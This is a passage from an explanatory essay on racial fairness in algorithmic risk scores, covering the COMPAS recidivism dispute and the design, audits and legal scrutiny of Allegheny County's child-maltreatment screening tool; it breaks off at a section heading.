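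A false positive rate can also fall without helping anyone. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) points out that police could lower the rate by arresting more innocent people whom the tool then rates low risk. If Broward police had arrested another 1,000 Black people who were never going to reoffend, and COMPAS had given them all low scores, the Black false positive rate would have dropped from 45% to 29%, but the 805 people already wrongly flagged would have been no better off.

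Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer a single threshold, which they derive from the costs and benefits of detention. If detaining someone costs c and preventing a crime is worth b, detention is worthwhile when the person's risk is at least c/b. A society that values preventing a crime at twice the cost of a detention should detain people with a risk of 50% or more. If the threshold differs by race, the court either releases some people above this level or detains some below it. They add that most violence is between people who know each other, so the victims of a bad release decision will often belong to the same community as the person released.

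Equalising false positive rates in Broward would require a higher threshold for Black defendants. A threshold of 5 gives white defendants a false positive rate of 23.5%. A threshold of 8 lowers the rate for Black defendants to 16%, so matching the white rate would require a threshold of 6 or 7 for Black defendants. The court would then flag a white defendant with a score of 5 but not a Black defendant with the same score. US law treats government decisions based explicitly on race as suspect, so judges would scrutinise such a rule closely.

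The case for one threshold depends on the assumption that an error does the same harm whoever suffers it. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that this may be false. If detaining a Black defendant does more social harm than detaining a white one, for instance, the same weighing of harms could justify separate thresholds. Chouldechova also thinks that letting PPV differ, possibly through separate thresholds, may sometimes be the best option.

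### The people wrongly flagged

The argument from the spread of risk is made from the position of someone who has to decide before the outcome is known. ProPublica asked readers to consider the defendant's position instead. The statistician Andrew Gelman told its reporters that a score might be unbiased "from the perspective of the sentencer" and still be biased from the perspective of a defendant.

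Kleinberg and colleagues argue that people in the higher-scoring group who don't go on to have the outcome have done nothing to warrant their higher scores. Chouldechova calculates how a flag could affect them under a simple policy that gives flagged people a longer penalty. Among people who are not arrested again, the racial gap in the average penalty equals the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag added 30 days in jail, Black defendants who are not arrested again would serve an average of 6.4 more days than their white counterparts.

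She also checked whether other facts about the defendants accounted for the gap. Among people with no new arrest, a Black defendant's odds of being flagged were 2.6 times a white defendant's. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.72 times as high, so longer criminal records don't explain all of the gap. This doesn't refute Corbett-Davies and Goel, because the defendants may have differed in other ways that affect risk, such as employment or drug use.

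Philosophers disagree about whether such a gap is unfair in itself. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* names Brian Hedden and Robert Long among those who deny that it is. The hypothetical table partly supports them, because a false positive gap can appear when nobody's risk has been misjudged, so it can't prove that a score is biased. But the gap does measure how the burden of mistakes is divided between groups, and a county that uses a score to decide whom to jail has reason to care about that even if the score is as accurate as it could be.

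Calibration does not prove that a score is fair either. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants only by neighbourhood and ignores their incomes and credit histories. If Black and white residents of each neighbourhood default equally often, the score is calibrated by race, yet the bank can use it to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in poorer areas. Leaving out relevant information through inexperience could have the same effect. In Broward, a given COMPAS score indicated roughly the same risk for Black and white defendants, but not for men and women. Women with a score of 7 were about as likely to be arrested again as men with a 5.

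### Base rate tracking

The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed another test in 2022, called base rate tracking. It requires the difference between two groups' average risk scores to match the difference between their base rates. If 51% of one group and 39% of another have the outcome, the average predicted risks should also be 12 points apart. A score that exaggerates the difference overstates the higher-scoring group's risk relative to the other's. Eva's later paper *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* connects the test to the idea that a tool should treat similar individuals similarly.

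A score calibrated in the strict sense automatically passes Eva's test, because its average in each group equals that group's base rate. A score can fail if it is calibrated only in the looser sense that the same score goes with the same rearrest rate in both groups. *Reevaluating COMPAS*, a 2023 workshop paper, measured how far COMPAS departs from the test in four ways and found a significant deviation each time. It concludes that people who accept the test have good reason to worry about racial bias in COMPAS.

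ProPublica had made a similar argument in its reply to Northpointe. COMPAS placed 59% of Black defendants in the higher-risk category, but only 51% were arrested again. For white defendants, the figures were 35% and 39%. This comparison is weaker than it looks because it uses flags instead of probabilities. In the hypothetical example above, the tool flags 60% of group A and 30% of group B, while the base rates are 44% and 32%. Yet its risk estimates are perfect, and their averages match the base rates.

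Applying the test properly to COMPAS requires converting ranks into probabilities, and the result depends on the conversion. A simple one assigns everyone in a risk level that level's overall rearrest rate, which Flores and colleagues put at 32%, 55% and 75% for the three levels. The average predicted risk is then about 51% for Black defendants and 42% for white defendants. This 9-point gap is smaller than the 13-point gap in actual rearrest rates in their sample, so under this conversion COMPAS understates the difference between the groups. A reader who took a score of 8 to mean an 80% risk would get a different result. It is therefore hard to interpret a failed test as bias against Black defendants without knowing the conversion and the direction of the error.

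Base rate tracking also conflicts with balanced errors. If x and y are the same in both groups, the difference between the groups' average scores is (y − x) times the difference between their base rates. Base rate tracking requires these two differences to be equal, which happens only when y − x = 1, which again means perfect prediction.

### Whether the choice of measure matters

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the computer scientist Narayanan (2025) thinks the argument over fairness measures is too narrow. He asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Jailing people before trial because of what they might do is controversial whatever their race, and defendants may have no practical way to understand or challenge a score. Equalising error rates would solve neither problem. He calls judging fairness from an algorithm's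 statistics "effectively a category error", because what happens to people depends on the institution that uses the algorithm.

His best example, which concerns the threshold, is a study in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. In Corbett-Davies and Goel's terms, c is so large relative to b that nobody's score reaches the threshold. A court that accepted this would not detain anyone on the basis of a risk score, so the dispute over false positives would largely cease to matter.

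The objection is right about what the measures leave out, but "category error" overstates the problem. Under Chouldechova's simple penalty policy, the gap in false positive rates directly produces a gap in days served by people who would not have been arrested again. In a real court, that link depends on how closely the court follows such a policy. It may have been weak in Broward, where the main release judge said he had not been relying on COMPAS. Narayanan himself still holds the view, from a textbook he co-wrote, that error rates are meaningful as a diagnostic but never as a constraint to satisfy.

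The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints, about how one person or group fares relative to another, from non-comparative ones. A Black defendant jailed because of a mistaken score could have both. The detention might be wrong no matter who suffered it, and the county might also be imposing such detentions on Black defendants more often. Ending these detentions would resolve both complaints, but equalizing error rates would leave the non-comparative one unresolved.

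## What rearrest data and judges' decisions add to the COMPAS case

ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which percentages to calculate, but both used new arrests as the outcome, while judges and the public care about new crimes. Police fail to catch many people who commit crimes and arrest some who have committed none. These errors would do little damage to a racial comparison if they were equally common for Black and white defendants, but if their rates differ, a score could pass every test in the COMPAS dispute and still misjudge one group.

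### How arrest can distort a fair comparison

Suppose a court releases 100 people from each of two groups, and 40 in each group commit a new crime. Police catch 90% of the offenders in group A and 60% of those in group B, and never arrest anyone who is innocent. The rearrest rate is then 36% for group A and 24% for group B. A score calibrated to arrest will on average rate group A 50% riskier than group B, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. A score equivalent to a 30% chance of arrest will also imply a 33% chance of reoffending in group A (0.30/0.9) but a 50% chance in group B (0.30/0.6).

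The error rates change too. Suppose that in each group, a tool flags 30 of the 40 people who reoffend and 15 of the 60 who don't. Suppose also that police are as likely to catch a reoffender the tool flagged as one it missed.

| | True rates, both groups | Recorded, group A | Recorded, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| FPR | 25% | 28% | 36% |
| FNR | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| PPV | 67% | 60% | 40% |

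An auditor with only arrest records would conclude that the tool was unfair to group B by both ProPublica's measure and Northpointe's, because 12 flagged people in group B committed crimes but were not arrested, and the auditor would count them as false alarms. Group A has only 3 such people.

If Broward's police caught a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, white defendants were in group B's position. The recorded false positive rates, 44.8% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants, would then both be too high, but the white rate would be off by more, so ProPublica would have understated the gap. If police caught a larger share of white reoffenders, ProPublica would have overstated it.

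### Whom police catch

Arrests are a racially skewed measure of drug offending. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, cite ample evidence that members of racial minorities run a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, which police find largely by looking for them. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2025), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, consider drug arrests too racially skewed to use in predicting recidivism.

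Violent crime is different, because police usually learn of it from a victim or witness. Many researchers therefore treat arrests for violence as the least biased measure available. Fogliato and colleagues tested this with about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. The researchers calculated the share that led to an arrest:

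| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

For robbery and assault, police arrested white offenders at a higher rate than Black offenders, the opposite of the pattern for drugs. Much of the difference comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In Nashville and its suburbs, the arrest rate was 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis had 51% of Tennessee's assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders, which produced most of the statewide gap of 20 percentage points in arrest rates.

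Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations. Police may put less effort into the less serious violence that Black victims suffer, or residents with reason to distrust the police may cooperate less. Most victims of Black offenders were Black, so neither explanation amounts to lenient treatment of Black communities.

The researchers also tried to isolate the effect of race with a regression that adjusted for the circumstances of each incident. White offenders' odds of arrest were about 27% higher for robbery and 3% to 4% higher for assault, and there was no significant difference for rape or murder. The researchers warn against relying on these figures, because the direction of the effect depended on which incidents they included. The data also leave out crimes that nobody reported to the police. In 2019, victims reported only about two in five violent incidents.

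A risk score trained on such records would underestimate the risk posed by people with characteristics common in Memphis. Its inputs would also be distorted, because prior arrests are an incomplete record of prior offences. The likely effect on COMPAS is unclear, because Florida was not among the 16 states. ProPublica also counted any new misdemeanour or felony arrest, so errors in drug arrests could partly offset errors in assault arrests.

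Switching to another outcome solves only part of the problem. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* predicts reconviction to avoid the biases in arrest data. This excludes some arrests of innocent people, but it still omits offenders whom police never caught, and it makes the outcome depend on the decisions of prosecutors and courts as well. Courts record missed hearings much more reliably, but missed hearings aren't what most people fear when a defendant is released.

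### Lay people against COMPAS

In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested whether COMPAS predicted rearrest better than untrained people. They recruited 400 people online and showed each one 50 short descriptions of Broward defendants. The descriptions gave each defendant's sex, age, current charge, and number of adult and juvenile offences, but not race. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A statistical model that used only age and the number of prior convictions also roughly matched COMPAS.

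Participants also wrongly predicted a new crime more often for Black defendants than for white ones, as COMPAS did, even though nobody had told them the defendants' race.

In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) responded to the finding about accuracy by pointing out that the experiment had made the task unusually easy. Participants saw only a handful of relevant facts, learned after every answer whether they had been right, and judged a sample in which nearly half of the defendants had a new arrest. Lin and colleagues varied these conditions in experiments with 645 people.

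On the original task, participants were 64% accurate and COMPAS was 65% accurate. The gap was wider for new arrests for violence, which were rarer, at only 11% of the Broward sample. COMPAS predicted this outcome with 89% accuracy, while participants reached 83% with feedback and 60% without it, because they greatly overestimated the risk. But predicting that nobody would be arrested for violence would have been as accurate as COMPAS.

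A ranking test gives stronger evidence for statistical tools. Lin and colleagues gave participants ten more facts, on matters such as work and drug use, about people in a southwestern state, and no feedback. The half of these people whom participants rated riskiest included 58% of those who later went back to prison, barely better than chance. The half rated riskiest by the LSI-R, an older and widely used risk tool, included 74%.

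*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk tools, attributes the lay participants' good performance in the 2018 study largely to feedback. That explanation doesn't fit the original task, because Lin and colleagues' participants still reached 62% on it without feedback. The high base rate and the short list of facts seem more important.

Lin and colleagues studied accuracy, not race, so their reply doesn't challenge Dressel and Farid's other finding, that people guessing from a defendant's age and record produced unequal error rates by race. The simple model that Rudin and colleagues described did too. Replacing COMPAS with a judge who sees the same facts would probably not remove the disparity. But the experiment can't show how judges would do in a courtroom, where they see much more than five facts.

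### Does race cause higher scores?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai go further than ProPublica by arguing that race causes higher COMPAS scores. They took 60,789 score records from ProPublica's files and compared Black people with everyone else. To make the groups alike in other respects, they used weighting, matching and a machine-learning method called a causal forest. They estimate that Black people receive scores 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar people who are not Black.

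These methods can adjust only for differences recorded in the data. The researchers write that they controlled for criminal history, socioeconomic status and location. Their list of variables includes sex, year of birth, marital status, language, and legal and custody status, but no prior offences, charges, jobs or neighbourhoods. COMPAS uses criminal history, so if Black defendants had longer records on average, the estimates would be positive even for a score that ignored race. These estimates are therefore weaker evidence than ProPublica's regression, which did include prior offences.

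The article also claims that software like COMPAS amplifies the bias in its data. In the records, Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk label. When the researchers trained a standard model on the records, the ratio in its predictions rose to 2.66. But the model learned to predict COMPAS's own score, so the result shows that an imitation of COMPAS can be more unequal than COMPAS. It doesn't show that COMPAS is more unequal than the arrest data.

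Turning probabilities into yes-or-no answers can have this effect by itself. If 60% of one group and 40% of another have the label, a model whose only input is group membership is most accurate when it predicts the label for everyone in the first group and nobody in the second.

Their argument about the accuracy lost to fairness rules is better. Critics of these rules measure how much less accurately they predict arrests. If arrests are racially biased, part of that loss is in predicting police behaviour, which has no value for public safety. This is right in principle, but the researchers' own test shows how biased arrests would have to be for their rule to lose no useful accuracy.

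Researchers required a model to flag similar shares of Black people and others, then compared its predictions with two years of arrest records for 1,244 people. Without the requirement, the model flagged 218 of 621 Black people and 82 of 623 others. With it, the model flagged 14 and 9, so it achieved equality by rating almost everyone low risk. Of the 262 Black people with a new arrest, it flagged 12, down from 155. This drop would lose no useful information only if the arrests of the other 143 people indicated nothing about offending. Requiring equal error rates instead had a smaller effect, reducing the number flagged among the same 262 people from 200 to 129.

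Cofone and Khern-am-nuai concede that a fairness rule might overcorrect, and that knowing whether it does requires an estimate of the bias in arrests. The evidence on violent crime suggests that a single estimate would not be enough, because the bias varies by offence and place and sometimes reverses.

### The gap among low-risk defendants

In *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025) looked at when people were rearrested as well as whether they were. They followed 8,690 Broward defendants from release until a new arrest, a return to custody for another reason, or the end of the records. They then compared Black and white defendants within each COMPAS risk level.

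The researchers found no significant difference in rearrest between Black and white defendants rated medium or high risk. Among those rated low risk, Black defendants were rearrested sooner and more often, with a gap of up to 6.5 percentage points. The gap became statistically detectable after about nine months. It remained when they compared people with the same score on the 1-to-10 scale and when they adjusted for other recorded characteristics. After that adjustment, Black defendants' rate of rearrest at any given time was 1.25 times the rate for white defendants.

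The evidence became strong enough to show a gap at nine months, but a smaller gap may have existed earlier. Flores and colleagues had already found a similar overall difference in the low-risk category. A low score understated Black defendants' chance of rearrest relative to white defendants', contrary to the usual complaint about COMPAS.

COMPAS may also have understated low-risk Black defendants' chance of offending. Han and colleagues suggest that Black defendants may have had less access to stable housing, jobs and support after release, which could lead to more crime. If so, COMPAS's scores for low-risk Black defendants were too low. The researchers also mention that police may have enforced the law more intensively against Black defendants. In that case, the scores may have been correct, and the error would be in the arrest records. The Broward data can't distinguish between these explanations.

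### What judges do with a score

An unequal score harms defendants only if it changes what happens to them. A Wisconsin judge cited Eric Loomis's high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison, and Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose formula was secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the best-known ruling on the use of such scores in sentencing, the state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to let them determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required written warnings with each score, including one that studies had raised questions about the tool's treatment of minority offenders.

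*Unequal Uncertainty (2025)* doubts that such warnings make judges sceptical, because judges have limited means of evaluating a risk tool and tend to anchor on a number they have seen. Studies of judges' decisions suggest a different problem: judges often depart from the score, and in some places they do so unequally by race. None of the studies below tested COMPAS.

The strongest design is a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial tool that uses nine factors. Researchers gave judges the PSA's recommendation in some of 1,891 cases and withheld it in the rest. Judges who saw the recommendation followed it 70% of the time, though they would presumably have made many of those decisions anyway. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges' false positive and false negative rates for reoffending did not differ significantly between cases with and without the recommendation,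 whatever the defendant's race or sex. However, a trial of this size could miss a modest effect, especially within one racial group.

In 2003 Virginia introduced a sentencing tool meant to keep low-risk people out of prison. The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges changed their sentencing at first but relied on the tool less over time. Black defendants received sentences 12% to 24% longer than those of white defendants with the same risk score, and a difference remained after the economists adjusted for the judge and the sentence that state guidelines recommended. Judges also gave defendants under 23 sentences almost 30% shorter than those of older people at the same risk level, although youth is one of the main reasons for a high score. Stevenson and Doleac detected no fall in crime. They estimated that if judges had strictly followed the tool, imprisonment would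 have fallen sharply and recidivism would have risen slightly. This estimate assumes that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score.

Kentucky made pretrial risk assessment mandatory in 2011. In an earlier study, Stevenson found that missed court dates and pretrial crime both rose afterwards. Rural courts responded more than urban ones. Rural defendants had been about 8 percentage points more likely to be detained than urban defendants, but after the law this gap shrank and then reversed. Because Kentucky's Black residents live mostly in its cities, the difference between rural and urban courts could by itself widen the statewide racial gap, even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), by Alex Albright, found that individual judges also treated defendants unequally, overriding the recommendation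 of leniency more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants.

In Virginia and Kentucky, part of the disparity came from how judges acted on the score, which an audit of the score alone would miss. These results don't prove that following scores more closely would be fairer, but a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and others suggests that it could be. They trained an algorithm on pretrial cases and found that judges released defendants with a predicted 75% risk of misconduct, mostly missed court dates, almost as often as those with a 48% risk. In simulations, letting the algorithm decide could have cut misconduct by up to 24.7% or detention by up to 41.9%, while reducing racial disparities. In the PSA trial, by contrast, following the tool's recommendations would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than judges' own decisions did.

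Overriding a score can also be the right decision. Victoria Angelova and her co-authors (2025) studied 62 judges who were randomly assigned cases, and found that some made better decisions than the algorithm. The more successful judges were less likely to release people who faced violent charges or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. Less successful judges tended to jail defendants with out-of-state addresses, although having such an address did little to predict misconduct.

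## How Allegheny County's child-maltreatment score is built and where race can enter it

Staff at a child-abuse hotline often have to decide whether to investigate a family before anyone has visited or spoken to them, whereas a judge usually sees a defendant before deciding anything. In Allegheny County, a call screener takes down the allegation, checks it against official records and identifies the other people in the household. The screener then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) and consults a supervisor, who decides whether to screen the report in for investigation or screen it out.

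Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every allegation of physical or sexual abuse, whatever the score, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023). The county can choose whether to investigate reports of neglect, truancy or parents' substance use, which made up about 82% of the total after the tool was introduced.

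Before 2016 screeners could already look up county records, but they had little time to read them and no consistent way to weigh them. A screener might decide one case on a father's recent criminal record and overlook such a record in a similar case. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that when researchers scored past referrals with the model, they found that staff had screened out 27% of the highest-risk cases and screened in 48% of the lowest-risk ones. This finding was the county's main argument for the tool. The model's ratings did predict what happened next. Among the highest-risk children whose families staff investigated, half were in foster care within two years.

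### From linked records to a score

The county keeps a data warehouse that links records from 21 sources, including child protection, the county jail, and publicly funded mental health and drug treatment. The tool draws on records of everyone named in the report, including other children, parents and the alleged perpetrator.

The developers trained the model on reports from 2010 to 2014 that the county had investigated, to predict whether a child would be removed from home within two years. They give two reasons for choosing this outcome in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018), which they wrote with the statistician who had analysed the COMPAS dispute. Removal is easy to observe and, in their view, a good proxy for severe maltreatment. Call screeners also don't decide on removals,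 so they can't directly make the tool's predictions come true.

Version 1 used 71 variables to predict a child's removal from home. The developers started Version 2 with 451 variables and narrowed them to 126 using LASSO, a statistical method that gives the less useful variables a weight of zero.

The software ranks children by their predicted probability of removal and divides the ranking into 20 equal groups. A score of 20 places a child in the top 5% of the developers' test data. In Version 2's test data, courts removed about 55% of the children who scored 20, so the top score doesn't mean that removal is nearly certain. Two children who both score 19 may differ more in risk than a child who scores 6 and one who scores 10.

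Each child in the household receives a score, but the screener sees only the highest. If it is 18 or more and the household includes a child under 16, the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" label instead of a number, and the software selects investigation by default, which a supervisor can override. In the tool's first full year, staff investigated only 63% of the reports it had marked for mandatory investigation. The software now also defaults to no investigation when the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven. The county says investigators and courts don't see the score.

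| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | August 2016 | December 2018 |
| Target outcomes | Removal, and a new report after a screen-out | Removal only |
| Public-benefits records | Yes | No |
| Birth records | No | Yes |
| Type of allegation | No | Yes |
| Default against investigation | No | Yes |

By 2023 the county was using a third version, which included diagnoses of mental and behavioural disorders. Version 2 had omitted most of these because the categories in the source records had changed.

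Although race is not an input, scores differ by race. Through 2017, 47% of Black children and 39% of white children received scores of 15 to 20, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services.

### Removal as a proxy for maltreatment

The most basic difficulty is that removal is an official decision. The ACLU's *Family Surveillance by Algorithm* (2021) points out that a child's removal does not necessarily mean that anyone maltreated the child, just as an arrest does not prove a crime. A removal happens only after someone reports the family, staff screen the report in, and an investigation leads to a court order. Unequal treatment at any of these steps affects the data the model learns from. The county's current website obscures this by calling the score an estimate of the chance of "experiencing harm within two years".

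The county replies that removal is "reasonably independent" of the child welfare system because a judge decides and all sides have lawyers. This offers some protection against a caseworker's prejudice, but the judge sees only families who have come to the agency's attention, and the score now influences which families those are.

Version 1's second target, whether someone would report a screened-out child again within two years, was more exposed to this problem. The screener saw whichever of the two scores was higher. Vaithianathan and colleagues found that high scores for re-reporting could reflect custody disputes with frequent calls. They also identified the initial report as the most racially disproportionate step in the process, so a model that predicted reports overrepresented Black children. Version 2 dropped the re-report target.

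In the developers' own fairness check, Chouldechova and colleagues tested a close copy of Version 1 on 14,417 investigated referrals not used for training. Among children who scored 20, courts had removed 50% of Black children and 30% of white children. A white child with a 20 had about the same risk of removal as a Black child with an 18. If removals are a fair measure of risk, the score was miscalibrated, and its highest values overstated white children's risk relative to Black children's.

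This is reassuring about race only if the removals were warranted. If officials removed Black children more readily than white children in similar danger, some of the gap between 50% and 30% would come from that bias, and the scores might be correct or even too high for Black children. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that the target may match real maltreatment better for some groups than for others. They also point out that the test covers only investigated referrals, although the tool also scores referrals that are not investigated.

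They also found two mistakes in the original validation. The developers had put some siblings from the same report in both the training and test data, and had chosen the variables using all the data. Both mistakes made the model look more accurate than it was. The corrected AUC for the copy was 0.74, compared with published figures of about 0.77 to 0.78. For Version 2, it was 0.74 for Black children and 0.77 for other children.

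To test the scores against something other than agency decisions, Vaithianathan and colleagues linked them to records from the children's hospital that most local families use. The table compares the odds of a later hospital visit for children in high-risk referrals with the odds for other referred children. The researchers included cancer as a check, because maltreatment should not cause it.

| Reason for hospital visit | Black children | Non-Black children |
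|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The link between scores and injuries is good evidence that the tool predicts more than how officials behave. The link is weaker for Black children. This could be because their scores depend more on past official attention, though there may be other explanations. The developers report no strong correlation between scores and cancer overall, but among non-Black children, higher scores were associated with significantly higher odds of cancer (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 2.43). Some of the link with injuries in that group may therefore come from general differences in health or hospital use.

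### Poor families leave more records

The political scientist Virginia Eubanks (2018) spent time with the county's call screeners. In *A Child Abuse Prediction Model Fails Poor Families*, she objected that the tool's variables cover only the use of public resources. Drug treatment through a public programme leaves a record that can count against a family, but treatment at a private clinic may not leave one. Her book *Automating Inequality* adds that a high score can be self-fulfilling, because it exposes a family to more scrutiny than others receive.

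Eubanks's objection is about poverty, but it also applies to race if Black families rely on public services more than other families do. Among households reported to the hotline between 2010 and 2014, 97% of those with a Black member had some record in the public-benefits data, compared with 80% of the rest.

The county said that Eubanks's account contained "numerous inaccuracies". Its most specific answer is that receiving benefits lowered the Version 1 score for 45% of families, compared with similar families who did not receive them. This refutes the idea that using a service always counts against a family, but benefits did not lower the score for the other 55%. Version 2 dropped the benefits records because their format had changed. It still uses a poverty rate and whether Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, paid for the child's birth.

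Bruce Noel, a county manager who oversees the call screeners, has accepted much of the criticism. He told the Associated Press for *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022) that people involved with public systems would get higher scores than "white middle class folks". The department's director, Erin Dalton, said she was considering adding private insurance data. This would make coverage more even, but it would also bring more families' medical information into the system.

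The developers also acknowledge that the score could disadvantage poor families because the government holds more data about them. They argue that screeners deciding without a score can be biased too, since a hurried screener may judge a family by its neighbourhood or hold Black families to a stricter standard. A score lets the county apply the same threshold to everyone. But if the county has fuller records on one group, two equally dangerous homes can still fall on different sides of that threshold.

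### What the 2023 audit found

In *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group examined how the tool's design affects different families. The county gave them its referral data from 2010 to 2014, with about 800 variables, and the weights of the model in use in July 2021, an updated Version 2. They counted a household as Black if the data recorded at least one person on the referral as Black.

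Several inputs record whether a person has ever been in a particular system, such as the county jail or juvenile probation. Among reported households, 65% of Black households and 40% of others had a member who had been in the county jail. For juvenile probation, the figures were 27% and 9%. These records can raise a family's score years later, and the family can do nothing to remove them. Earlier maltreatment reports also count until the law requires the county to delete them. Even reports that investigators found baseless count for at least a year and 120 days.

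The auditors retrained the model without the "ever" variables. Its AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737, so the county could have left them out with almost no loss of accuracy on its own main measure. But most of the racial gap would have remained. Among referrals naming five or more people, the original model recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others, a gap of 17.4 percentage points. Without these variables, the gap was still 15.6 points, evidently because other variables carried much of the same information.

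The audit found a similar problem with disability. The model used a record of behavioural health services, which can cover mental illness and addiction, as a sign of risk. When the auditors compared people whose data differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had such a record, those with the record scored up to 3 points higher, enough to move a family from 15 to 18 and make investigation the default. Removing the behavioural health data also hardly changed the AUC.

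One high-scoring child is enough for the tool to label a whole family high risk. In the auditors' example, three siblings score 5, 10 and 18, and the family is labelled high risk even if the report is about the child who scored 5. This is why Version 2's rules labelled 24% of referrals high risk, although about 15% of individual child records score 18 to 20.

When the auditors looked at individual scores, the shares of Black and non-Black families were similar at every score except 1 and 20. Using the household's highest score moved Black households further up the scale than others. Under the county's high-risk rule, the tool would have flagged 33% of Black households and 20% of others. Family size does not explain this gap, since Black households also scored higher than other households with the same number of children.

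There is a reasonable case for scoring every child, since county staff have to assess all the children on a report anyway and the developers call the choice of which child to list as the victim "somewhat arbitrary". A sibling with an 18 may be in danger. But the county could score every child and still show the screener all three scores. The developers also tested accuracy mostly on individual children, while the county acts on a household score. Under some of the household measures the auditors tried, accuracy was lower and racial disparities were larger.

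The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 but had received none when they published. In Associated Press' *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023), which appeared before the audit, the county said it included disability data because such data "is predictive of the outcomes", and added that parents with disabilities may need extra support. The model predicted removal almost as well when retrained without the behavioural health data, which weakens the first point. The county's main defence on race is that gaps in investigation rates narrowed after it adopted the tool, but simulations by outside researchers suggest that the score alone would have produced wider gaps.

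### The ethical review and the Justice Department

Before the launch, the county commissioned a review from Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, and Eileen Gambrill, a social work scholar at the University of California, Berkeley. Their report appears in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017). They approved the tool on conditions that included staff training, continued monitoring and tight control over who sees the scores. They argued mainly that staff already make screening decisions with biases and errors of their own, so not using the most accurate method available would be ethically questionable.

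Dare and Gambrill knew that the data contained racial disparities. Black children were almost three times as likely as white children to have contact with the child welfare system. They compared the AFST with predictive policing, in which past searches of young Black men lead to more searches. They thought the AFST was different because a high score leads to a closer look at the family and an offer of help, which can correct a mistaken score.

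That distinction is weaker than they suggest. Under Version 1, about 9% of investigations that followed discretionary reports led to the removal of at least one child within 90 days. A family may reasonably see such an investigation as a threat. Removals also enter the data that can be used to train later versions.

The review also mentioned a possible remedy that didn't depend on the score: the field screen, a preliminary check in person. At the time, staff had to make one whenever a report involved a child under seven. The developers had found that in these cases staff were more inclined to screen out Black children, while for older children they were more inclined to screen Black children in. When the county launched the tool, it required field screens only for families with a child under four, but let staff choose to make them at any age. Unless staff made up the difference with optional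 screens, the county was cutting back a practice that seemed to reduce racial disparity.

The US Justice Department has focused mainly on disability. In January 2023 the Associated Press reported that the department's civil rights lawyers had been examining the tool and had encouraged people to file complaints. Robin Frank, a Pittsburgh family lawyer, filed one for parents with disabilities whose seven-month-old daughter the county had taken into custody after a hospital visit. Frank said in ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* that a caseworker had told the parents that "the machine" had labelled them high risk. If so, the score had reached a caseworker who, according to the county, should never have seen it.

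Frank also said that the department formally opened an investigation in February 2023. The department declined to comment and does not appear to have announced any outcome. The county still uses the tool.

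## What happened to racial gaps after Allegheny County adopted the score

Studies of the AFST in practice seem to conflict. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) found that the score alone would have sent a much larger share of Black children than white children for investigation, and that staff reduced this gap. Studies of the years before and after the launch found that the tool narrowed the gap that staff had produced without it.

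Both findings can be true because the studies compare the county's actual decisions with different alternatives. Cheng and colleagues compare them with decisions based on the score alone, a policy the county has never used. The before-and-after studies compare them with the way staff decided until 2016.

### The score acting alone

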